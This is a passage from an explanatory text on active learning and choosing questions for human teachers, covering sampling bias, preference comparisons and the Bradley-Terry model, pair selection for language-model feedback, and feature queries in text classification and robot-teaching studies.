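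Theorists spent two decades asking whether active learning always helps when labels are noisy. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that, without noise, any method that learns from labels on randomly chosen examples can be converted, for a broad range of problems, into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, settled the noisy case by proving that, for every set of hypotheses, the main term in the number of labels is smaller for the best active learner, by a factor proportional to ν. This result concerns a specially designed algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that uncertainty sampling will help. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* shows that exponential savings in labels become possible again despite noise if the learner may decline to classify cases that are close to a coin toss.

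Some concepts are hard to find even without noise. Suppose a robot may put a glass down only on one stretch of a shelf, and that stretch is 1% of the shelf's length. Until the robot asks about a spot inside it, every answer is "no" and rules out very little. Finding the stretch could take about 100 questions, and two quick searches would then locate its edges. Settles cites a proof that learning a straight-line boundary can, in the worst case, take about 1/ε labels even with well-chosen questions, no fewer than with random ones. A teacher could avoid this slow search by pointing to one acceptable spot on the shelf, as the first house did for Cakmak's robot.

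Choosing questions also makes the training data unrepresentative, a problem called sampling bias. Dasgupta illustrates it with four groups of examples along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The first group is negative, and the second and fourth are positive. The third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. The learner must place one threshold and label everything to its right positive. Its first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups, so it starts with a threshold near the middle, inside the third group. It then keeps asking about the examples closest to that threshold and never checks the second group, which it wrongly treats as negative. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a threshold with 5% error, while one just before the second group would have 2.5%.

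A more cautious learner asks about any example on which its remaining hypotheses disagree, including those in the second group. Dasgupta tested such a learner on a simulated task with ten features, where the best possible error was 5%. It did no better than a learner that received every label until its error fell to about 8%. After 50 questions, it was as accurate as the other learner was after about 500 labels. The test was idealised because the learner used information about the best hypothesis that it would not have in practice.

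In Dasgupta's alternative, the learner groups the examples by similarity, asks about random members of each group and splits any group whose labels are mixed. It can then stop asking about groups that look uniform without ignoring any region completely. This works if the groups match the labels reasonably well. In one division of 10,000 images of handwritten digits into 50 groups, giving every image its group's most common label would mislabel only 12% of them.

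Finally, the chosen examples suit the model used to choose them, whereas a random sample is not tied to any one model. Settles warns that the chosen examples may be less useful if developers later switch to a different type of model, as they often do.

### Tests against random selection

Most of the early experiments that Settles reviewed found that active learning reduced the number of labels needed, although he notes that researchers may have published their successes more often than their failures. But Schein and Ungar found in 2007 that active learning sometimes needed more labels than random selection, even when the model stayed the same. A year later, Guo and Schuurmans found that standard selection rules often did much worse than random selection when they picked several examples at once. Baldridge and Palmer found in 2009 that active selection worked better than random selection with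 an expert teacher but worse with a novice.

Practitioners were slow to adopt active learning. Olsson cites a 2009 questionnaire in which only 20% of respondents had used it to speed up the labelling of language data. According to Settles, 91% of those who had used it in large projects said it fully or partly met their expectations, but people who expected it to work were presumably more likely to try it.

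Modern models usually start with a lot of knowledge from pretraining, so well-chosen labels add less. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared ways of training image classifiers with few labels. Active learning alone improved average accuracy by 1–4% over random selection. Pretraining and data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the labelled images, raised it by up to 60% even when the images to label were chosen at random. Adding active learning to the best combination of these methods still gave a small but reliable improvement with some selection rules. Margin sampling was among the most consistent, while rules based only on variety among the examples did not always beat random selection.

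The results for translation were weaker. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, tried six selection rules with three pretrained models and three language pairs. With 100 examples, the rules significantly beat random selection in only 7 of the 54 combinations, three of which used BALD. Each result came from only three runs, so the test could have missed small benefits.

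In a second experiment, Flores and colleagues trained the models on 100 random sets of 100 sentence pairs and measured how informative and varied each set was. Together, these measures explained only about 5–15% of the differences in performance, and the order of the examples mattered more than which examples were in the set. The selection rules tended to avoid sentences that the models already translated well, but the models improved most when they trained on those sentences. The threshold example assumes that a learner learns everything from the labels, but a pretrained translation model may already have learned the words and mainly need training to use them.

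*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from actively choosing which pairs of replies to compare when training language models, and suggests that the models' prior knowledge is one cause. The study tested only one selection strategy, on two datasets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is also unclear how far the results extend to a robot or chatbot learning what one person wants, since pretraining may provide little information about that person.

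Active selection seems to do better in classification. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) found that it helped pretrained language models classify the sentiment of texts. *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026) describes a program that learned to tell galaxies with active nuclei from star-forming galaxies. Across 1,000 repetitions with 100 labels, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.928 with active learning and 0.899 with random selection. The worst active run scored 0.914 and the worst random run scored 0.869, so active learning also gave some protection against an unlucky sample.

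The order of the questions matters less if the teacher will eventually answer all the useful ones. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), people corrected a system that looks for defects, and active selection made no significant difference to its final accuracy in any of 15 categories. There were enough corrections to cover all the system's mistakes in either order. In the metal nut category, the active version reached its best performance after 4 rounds of corrections instead of 9. An earlier test with one random seed had suggested that passive selection was better in most categories, but the researchers withdrew that finding after running more seeds.

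## Asking which of several behaviours is better

In a comparison query, the teacher sees two or more behaviours and says which is better. The table-laying robot might show two short videos. In one it works quickly and leaves a glass near the edge, and in the other it takes twice as long and puts the glass in the middle. The teacher clicks on one, and the system fits its reward model to many such choices.

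### From choices to rewards

Most systems link choices to rewards with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden reward R, and that people usually pick the behaviour with the higher one:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))].

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the teacher makes fewer mistakes. For a given β, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. With β = 1, the teacher chooses A 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

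Training then goes as follows:

1. The system shows the teacher two trajectories and records the choice.
2. The reward model scores both trajectories.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability p for the choice the teacher made.
4. The program adjusts the model to make that choice more probable, in proportion to 1 − p.

The lower the probability p that the model gave the teacher's answer, the more that answer changes the model. Suppose the model scores the quick video 1 point above the careful one. If the teacher picks the quick video, p is 0.73 and the program widens the gap by a step proportional to 0.27. If the teacher picks the careful video, p is 0.27 and the program narrows the gap by a step proportional to 0.73.

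### Easier to give, but with less in them

With comparisons, people don't have to score behaviour numerically or demonstrate a task with a robot that has many joints, both of which were described earlier as difficult. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) use comparisons as feedback for these two reasons.

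Comparisons also avoid differences in how people use a scale. A teacher who never gives more than 7 out of 10 and one who never gives less than 7 can still agree on which video is better. But comparisons don't remove disagreements about what matters. The people who scored the robot's answers in Set gave partial credit for different things, and might well have ranked two wrong answers differently.

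A click doesn't record how strongly the teacher feels. Someone who slightly prefers the careful video and someone horrified by the glass at the edge give the same click. The Bradley–Terry formula infers strength only from how consistently people choose. If they pick A over B nine times in ten, the best-fitting difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they pick A every time, the best-fitting difference grows without limit unless the developers constrain it, even if A is only a little better and everyone notices.

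The click also doesn't show why the teacher chose the careful video. The reason may have been the position of the glass, the slower movement or something in the background, and the system needs further comparisons to tell which.

One small extension is an "about equal" button. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person can perceive:

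P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))],

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

With δ = 1, the formula predicts that people press the button 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The button therefore gives some evidence about how strong a preference is, and people don't have to invent one when they have none.

### Two early ways to pick the pair

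In 2017, two groups published different methods for choosing which behaviours to compare. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues used query by committee. They trained several reward models to predict which behaviour a person would choose, then asked the person about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation" and found that it made the agent perform worse in some tasks.

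*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used the method in every experiment because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection methods.

Sadigh and colleagues worked on simulated driving, and their system created the two trajectories to be compared instead of picking them from a collection. It used volume removal, which means choosing the pair for which the person's answer should eliminate the most of the remaining space of reward functions. In their tests, this method reached the desired reward faster than asking without active selection or actively selecting from existing trajectories.

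Volume removal has a flaw, which Bıyık and colleagues exposed two years later. For a pair of behaviours, the expected volume removed is

1 − P̄(A)² − P̄(B)²,

where P̄(A) is the probability that the teacher will choose A, averaged over the learner's reward functions. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when P̄(A) is one half. But the average can be one half for very different reasons.

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses: the teacher mainly values speed, or the teacher mainly values care. It could show the teacher the quick video and the careful one, or the same video twice.

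| Pair | Chance of choosing the first if the teacher values speed | Chance if the teacher values care | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and careful | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| The same video twice | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The average is 50% in both rows, so volume removal scores the two pairs equally. Information gain doesn't, because it subtracts the uncertainty about the teacher's choice that would remain even if the robot knew what the teacher valued. For the identical videos, that uncertainty is the full bit, so the gain is zero. For the quick and careful videos, it is H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Choosing the quick video raises the robot's belief that the teacher values speed from 50% to 90%, whereas choosing either of the identical videos leaves that belief unchanged.

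Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options is always among the best possible questions by the volume removal rule. The rule worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually got stuck before finding an identical pair, but it still often produced options that were nearly identical. If a robot's hypotheses about the teacher's preferred speed range from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead it to offer 4.9 and 5.1. That pair splits the hypotheses in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The rule used by Christiano and colleagues at least avoids identical options, because all the models predict 50% for them and so their predictions don't differ.

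### Questions that people can answer

Information gain favours questions whose answers are hard for the learner to predict but easy for the teacher to give. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, and the learner learned faster with information gain in all of them. The "about equal" button helped volume removal, since identical options were no longer its ideal question, but information gain was still faster. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain's questions. Random questions were almost as easy to answer, so ease alone doesn't explain the faster learning.

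The researchers then asked 15 people about the driving and tossing simulations and 12 about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

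Information gain also makes it simpler to decide when to stop asking, provided the designer can express the effort of answering in bits. The robot can stop as soon as no single question is worthwhile, without looking further ahead. Later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so a series of questions can't be worthwhile either. This doesn't hold when questions are judged by how much they improve the robot's decision, as the question "Do you care?" showed for the robot carrying a glass.

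All this depends on the formula for how people choose. If a teacher is much less reliable than the formula predicts, questions the program rates as easy may be hard for that person. Bıyık and colleagues suggest fitting the formula to each user.

### Learning the behaviour instead of the parameters

Information gain treats every parameter of the reward function as equally worth knowing. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this wastes questions, because many different parameters lead to the same behaviour and some matter only in situations the robot will rarely meet. For example, a robot that will work only in a flat needs to know little about its owner's preferences concerning stairs.

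Their rule starts with a measure f of how well two reward functions agree. The designer chooses it to suit the task. It might record whether the functions predict the same choices, for example, or whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The rule then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest

Σ P(a) × average of f(R, R′),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. R and R′ are two reward functions drawn at random from the learner's belief after hearing a. If all the remaining functions agree by this measure, more questions would add nothing, even if their parameters still differ widely. Ordinary information gain is a special case of the rule.

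An earlier method also aimed at behaviour. It showed the teacher the best trajectory under each of two rival reward functions, chosen because mistaking one for the other would do the most damage. That method requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any reward function, whereas Ellis and colleagues need only a sample of reward functions and a way to compare them.

The new rule's advantage should be largest when a robot learns in one setting and works in another, so Ellis and colleagues tested it under those conditions. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm asked where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the researchers judged the learned reward on a different make of arm. In another, the learner compared comments from a Reddit forum about pets' health, and the researchers tested the learned reward for good writing on a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain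 in both experiments and in a synthetic task with 15 features, by as much as 85%.

A program answered all the questions in these experiments, choosing the better option about 95% of the time. The designer's choice of measure may also matter less than it should in theory. On Reddit, the version designed to predict choices ended up ranking comments better than the version designed to rank them. The method relies on sampling whole reward functions, and the researchers left extending it to large neural networks for future work.

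### Comparing reward functions

The person teaching a robot is sometimes also its programmer, who can read and edit a reward formula. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have such a person choose between formulas instead of videos.

In one example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten about overnight flights, because the assistant never chose one. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

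Alice's final formula shows only that the $7 flight is her favourite among those on offer. To learn more, the system has to ask about options she would normally reject. It offers her two formulas that ignore stopovers and differ in how they weigh price against flying overnight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, and the system infers that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

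The inference uses the same kind of choice model as Bradley–Terry. The system assumes that Alice judges each formula by the behaviour it would produce in the situation in front of her, so it doesn't take the chosen formula as a full statement of her wishes. This lets it infer a complicated reward from choices between simple formulas. It uses information gain to choose which formulas to offer.

In simulations with 20 features, after as few as five questions, having the designer choose from even a small random set of formulas taught the system more than letting the designer choose from all of them. Actively selected sets did better still, and their lead grew as random sets became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty. The first question was the exception, because at that point a larger set reveals more about the best behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues expect people to struggle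 when two formulas differ in many features, so they also tried asking the designer to set only a few weights.

### Rankings and groups

A teacher can also rank several behaviours. Four behaviours have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can carry up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair. One way to model a ranking is as a series of choices, where picking the best of four carries up to 2 bits, the best of the remaining three about 1.6, and the better of the last two 1. A ranking of four also gives the order within all six pairs, but a program that counts these as six separate answers overstates the evidence, because some follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

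The extra information takes more work to give, since the teacher has to watch four videos and keep them in mind. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to reduce this effort by letting people compare groups of behaviours. The program clusters similar movements of a simulated robot and displays them as a circular chart, with single behaviours on the inside and progressively larger clusters around them. The user clicks on two clusters, watches the videos, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made.

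The program turns each answer into several pairs. Groups of five and three behaviours could give 15 pairs, but the researchers found that using all of them often left the robot stuck with a mediocre policy. They therefore sample only as many pairs as the larger group has members, here five, and include every behaviour at least once.

The overview is meant to help people find the comparisons a robot needs at its current stage. A robot learning to walk starts by falling over. If the teacher says only that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. The teacher also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still. One robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences that the researchers gave in 34 minutes.

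In simulations of six tasks, a program gave 400 answers by each method. When it chose the groups itself, the final policies earned 69% more normalised reward than with ordinary pairs. But it used the true rewards to choose them, and people may not choose as well. Group answers also produced more training pairs, an average of 690 compared with 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of pairs, the advantage over ordinary pairs shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In this test, groups chosen purely by the ensemble's disagreement did significantly worse than ordinary pairs. A pair taken from a group therefore seems less useful than one judged directly, unless the person choosing the groups knows what to look for.

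Ten people who use reinforcement learning at work taught a one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes comparing its behaviours in pairs and 21 minutes comparing them in groups. They produced 87% more preferences with groups, and their error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Seven of the ten got a better robot with groups, but the average improvement was not statistically significant with so few people. They found the group interface more useful and more demanding, and rated the pair interface easier to use. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time, which rules out the present design for language models, because they can write far more replies than that.

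### Choosing pairs for language models

For a language model, the two behaviours are usually replies to the same prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls the common practice mechanical. Developers generate a few replies to each prompt, then have someone label either one pair or every pair. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairs are often redundant and that adaptive selection works better when human labels are scarce.

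*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest reduction in the number of choices needed. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a wide range of prompts, including writing, coding and science. Their system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, and selects which replies to compare based on its estimate of how uncertain it is about rewards. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000. The researchers project that with a million choices, the reduction would reach a thousandfold.

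Better questions account for only part of this improvement. The standard method collected all its choices before training began, using replies from the original model, while the new one kept collecting choices between replies from the model as it improved. The researchers also added a small positive number to every training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance seen in earlier methods of this kind. The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, and the choices came from a reward model that the researchers had built on a much larger language model and trained on real human feedback.

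*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of pair choice more cleanly. The researchers generated replies to each prompt with 30 language models, used various rules to select pairs of replies, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting set of pairs. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of training in place of a reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers also trained reward models on the same pairs. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark scores, which have a maximum of 1.

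| Rule | Replies it pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Those whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that both look good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that looks good and one that looks bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Those with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
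| DeltaQwen | One from a large model and one from a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues invented two rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, that aim to select pairs of replies with a large gap in quality. The language model did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full set collected without active selection. DeltaQwen needs no labels because it treats the larger model's reply as the better one. It did best with DPO but badly with two other training methods, and a reward model trained on its pairs performed poorly.

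These results seem to contradict *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs. There is good mathematics behind that view. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, one answer's information about the weights is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²,

where p is the probability of choosing the first reply. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and only 0.09 when p is 90%. The best pair for estimating the weights therefore contains two replies that are about equally good but differ in many ways. Identical replies are useless because they have no difference in features.

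But DPO also trains the language model on each pair, making the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. When both replies are good, the model can learn little from the contrast, even if the choice reveals a lot about the judge's taste. This would explain why InfoMax did worse than random selection for the language model and about as well as random selection for the reward model. Judges are also less likely to make mistakes when the replies differ greatly in quality.

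Large gaps don't always help either. The strategy that barely helped in *Random Is Hard to Beat* first picks the prompts on which the model's replies vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. It may have done poorly because all its candidates came from the model in training, so even the largest gaps may have been modest, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair replies from models of very different sizes.

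Active selection did protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, the model sometimes collapsed, and its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 percentage points in one setting. With active selection, it hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Active selection also made each cycle of asking and training take about 20 times as long. The delay is hard to justify when another language model supplies the labels, as in this study and in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. It might be acceptable if a doctor had to judge each pair of medical answers, but only if active selection reduced the number of pairs.

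## Questions about which features matter

A robot could ask a teacher directly about the reason for a choice instead of inferring it from further comparisons. For example, it could ask, "Does it matter how close the glass is to the edge?" This is a feature query, a question about whether some property matters to the task or which values it may take.

### One word in place of many documents

Much of the evidence on feature queries comes from programs that sort text, because their features are mostly words, which people already understand. Suppose a program has to find news stories on one topic. One word out of 30,000 signals the topic perfectly, and every other word has a 50% chance of appearing in any story. Each story that a person labels rules out about half of the remaining words, so the program needs about log₂ 30,000 ≈ 15 labels to find the right one. If the program instead asks about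 that word and the person says it signals the topic, that one answer is enough.

*Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) gives the example of stories about two hurricanes, Mitch and George. "Storm" appears in 50% of the stories about Mitch and 75% of those about George, so it is a good sign that a story is about a hurricane but a poor guide to which one. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the stories about Mitch and in none about George. A program trained on only a few labelled stories can't determine which of these words to rely on, but most people could.

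A program that asked about random words would almost always hear "no", so it needs a shortlist. Raghavan and colleagues' program builds one by asking about documents and words in turn:

1. It picks the document whose topic it is least sure of, and the person labels it.
2. It scores every word and short phrase by how much its presence reveals about the topic, using the labelled documents and the five unlabelled ones that look most likely to be on topic.
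3. It shows the person the ten highest-scoring words, and the person ticks the relevant ones.
4. It multiplies the counts of the ticked words by ten in every document, retrains, and returns to step 1.

The score in step 2 is

Σ P(c, t) log [P(c, t) / (P(c) P(t))],

where c records whether a document is on topic and t whether it contains the word. It favours words that already look predictive. The information gain of the question itself would instead be highest for words that the person is as likely to tick as not.

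Step 4 works because the classifier, a support vector machine, is trained to keep its weights small. Suppose an on-topic document contains word A once and word B twice, while an off-topic document contains A twice and B once. The classifier gives the two words weights of equal size. If the person ticks A, its counts become 10 and 20, and the classifier gives it ten times the weight of B. One extra occurrence of A now affects the decision a hundred times as much as one extra B. The person doesn't have to say whether A counts for or against the topic, because the labels show that. Words without a tick keep some influence in case the person missed a useful one.

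Eight people, none of whom had worked with these collections, judged words and documents for the study, taking an average of 2.8 seconds per word and 14.3 seconds per document. They recognised 65% of the 20 most predictive words for each topic, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. One person often confused stories about company earnings with stories about acquisitions, but still recognised 14 of the 20 most predictive words for earnings.

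Raghavan and colleagues then replayed these judgements in simulated training sessions. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

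For the first four topics, judging words gave most of the improvement that 15 extra documents gave, but it saved only about a minute. At the measured speeds, seven documents and five rounds of ten words take about four minutes, and 22 documents take about five. Hurricane Mitch is the exception, probably because a few names identify the topic. The real saving may be larger, because people judged the words one at a time here and Raghavan and colleagues expected them to be faster with a list.

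Feature queries help most at the start, when there are few labels. The classifier's weight is then spread over thousands of words, and a person can identify the ones that matter. In the Hurricane Mitch sessions, asking about words after the tenth round added little. With 1,000 labelled documents, the classifier did better using every word than using only the best ones.

### Asking what a word signals

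Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, asked people to label features rather than just tick them. Their program divides apartment advertisements into fields such as rent, neighbourhood and contact details by labelling every word. It shows the person a word such as "call", and the person names the field or fields it signals, here "contact", or skips the word.

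The program turns the answer into a target. For "call", the target is 100% contact. For "included", which one user assigned to both utilities and features of the apartment, it is 50% each. The program then finds every place where the word occurs in the unlabelled advertisements and averages the model's predictions there. Training reduces the penalty

Σ g(y) log [g(y) / p̄(y)],

where g(y) is the target share for field y and p̄(y) is the model's average. If "call" occurs 200 times, one answer affects the model's predictions in all 200 places. The model also learns about clues that tend to accompany the word, such as a phone number nearby.

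Calculating the information gain of each question would mean retraining the model for every possible answer. Druck and colleagues use a cheaper score instead:

score = log(number of occurrences) × average entropy of the model's predictions there.

Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times with an average entropy of 0.5, "parking" 50 times with 1.0, and a misspelt street name twice with 1.2. Ranking by total entropy would favour "the", and ranking by average entropy would favour the street name. Multiplying each average by the natural logarithm of the word's count gives scores of 3.5, 3.9 and 0.8, so the program asks about "parking".

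In preliminary tests, people took about 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label each word of a text. Druck and colleagues used these times to simulate ten minutes of teaching by each method. They also tested the program on splitting references from research papers into fields such as author and title.

| What the program asks about | Advertisements | References |
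|---|---|---|
| Whole texts, chosen by uncertainty | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| The most frequent features | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Features chosen by the combined score | 74.6% | 88.1% |

Most of the improvement on the advertisements came from asking about features at all, but on the references, whether the method worked better than labelling whole texts depended on which features it asked about. The simulated teacher took its answers from the correct labels, so it made fewer mistakes than a person would.

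Three real users also taught the program for ten minutes by each method, and all three got better results by labelling features. Two of them did even better when the program showed related words in groups of five. But after every two minutes of questions, they had to wait four to six minutes for the model to retrain. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a program that presents words and documents together for users to label and retrains fast enough for interactive use.

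### The questions people ask when they are learning

Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz (2012) suspected that people would find it easiest to answer the kinds of question they themselves ask. In the first experiment in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, 12 people learned four tasks from pairs of video demonstrations. The tasks were abstract versions of making a sandwich (from coloured circles), sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring. Participants could ask the experimenter anything except what the task was for, and then had to perform it from new starting positions.

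They asked about 41 questions each over the four tasks. On average, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a label, such as whether a step was correct, and only 4% asked for a demonstration. The feature questions fell into four subtypes:

| Subtype | Form | Example | Share of feature questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does this feature matter? | Does it matter how I hold the block? | 28% |
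| Invariance test | Must it have this value? | Does the top circle have to be green? | 35% |
| Value test | May it have this value? | Can I lower the block without tilting it? | 27% |
| Value request | What values may it have? | How far do I lower it? | 10% |

These questions narrow down the task by different amounts. An answer that the top circle must be green gives the learner a firm rule, while an answer that it may be green leaves open whether other colours are acceptable. A value request can identify all the acceptable values in one answer, but that answer may be harder for a robot to interpret than a "yes" or "no".

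The set-up probably inflated the share of feature questions. Participants could replay the demonstrations whenever they liked, so they had less reason to ask for another. Cakmak and Thomaz also defined feature questions broadly, counting any question about an aspect of the task in general terms.

In 59% of the feature questions, people pointed, gestured or moved an object to show which feature they meant, for example by trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same for features that are hard to describe in words, such as the angle of its hand around a particular axis.

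### A robot that asks three kinds of question

In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. They moved its arm through each task twice, and it then asked two questions. For the cereal, Simon poured in a particular way and asked whether that was acceptable. For the salt, it moved its arm to a new position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked whether it had to keep the bottle's starting angle and whether it could pour from different heights. Each person then ranked the three kinds of question.

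| Query | Votes for smartest | Votes for least smart | Votes for easiest | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 11 | 3 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | 13 | 1 | 5 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

The differences in smartness were statistically significant, but those in ease were not. People answered label queries quickly, but Simon took 14 seconds to ask one because it had to perform the whole movement. Counting both asking and answering, a label or feature query took about 17 seconds and a demonstration query about 31.

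Feature queries were also the hardest for some people to understand. The experimenter repeated at least one of Simon's feature questions for five people. Excluding those cases, answers took an average of 4.1 seconds. One person said the feature question "actually made me think". Most answers to label and feature queries were a plain "yes" or "no", even when the person knew of an exception. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal but wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box.

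The sample was small. Cakmak and Thomaz also scripted all six questions and used each kind of query with only one task, so some of the differences may come from the particular questions or tasks. The experiment had no learning algorithm, so it couldn't show which questions would have taught Simon the most. Participants' rankings of how informative the questions were showed no clear pattern.

### Inventing a good question and recognising one

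Informativeness is easier to measure in a game. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) used a version of Battleship in which three ships are hidden on a grid of 36 squares, giving about 1.6 million possible boards. Forty people saw 18 partly revealed boards and typed one question about each. The researchers translated the questions into short programs, ran them on the boards that were still possible, and calculated each question's information gain.

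Only 13% of the 605 usable questions asked about a single square, the only kind that earlier versions of the game allowed. The rest asked about things like the ships' lengths, whether they were horizontal, and whether they touched. These questions averaged 1.26 bits of information, compared with 0.75 for questions about one square.

Unlike Cakmak and Thomaz's participants, the players often asked for a value directly. They asked 185 times how long a ship was and 71 times whether it had a particular length. If lengths of 2, 3 and 4 squares are equally likely, asking for the length yields log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits on average, while asking "Is it 3 squares long?" yields 0.92. A ship's length is also easy to state, unlike the full range of acceptable ways to hold a block.

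Still, people rarely came up with the best questions. How often they asked a question correlated only weakly with its information gain (0.16 on average). But when 45 other people ranked six ready-made questions for each board, their rankings correlated strongly with the calculated values (0.89 on average). A third group of 41, who received answers and could earn money by using them, did about as well. People seem to be much better at recognising an informative question than at inventing one, at least when they only have to compare six.

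Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, improved language models' questions by separating these two steps. The model suggests several yes-or-no questions, and a program runs each one on a sample of possible boards to find the share p on which the answer is "yes". If a fraction ε of answers are wrong, the question's information gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε).

If one answer in ten is wrong, even a question that splits the possible boards in half provides only 0.53 bits of information. For Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models in the study, choosing the highest-scoring suggestion reduced the share of useless questions from 18.5% to 0.2%.

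### When the two sides don't share a feature

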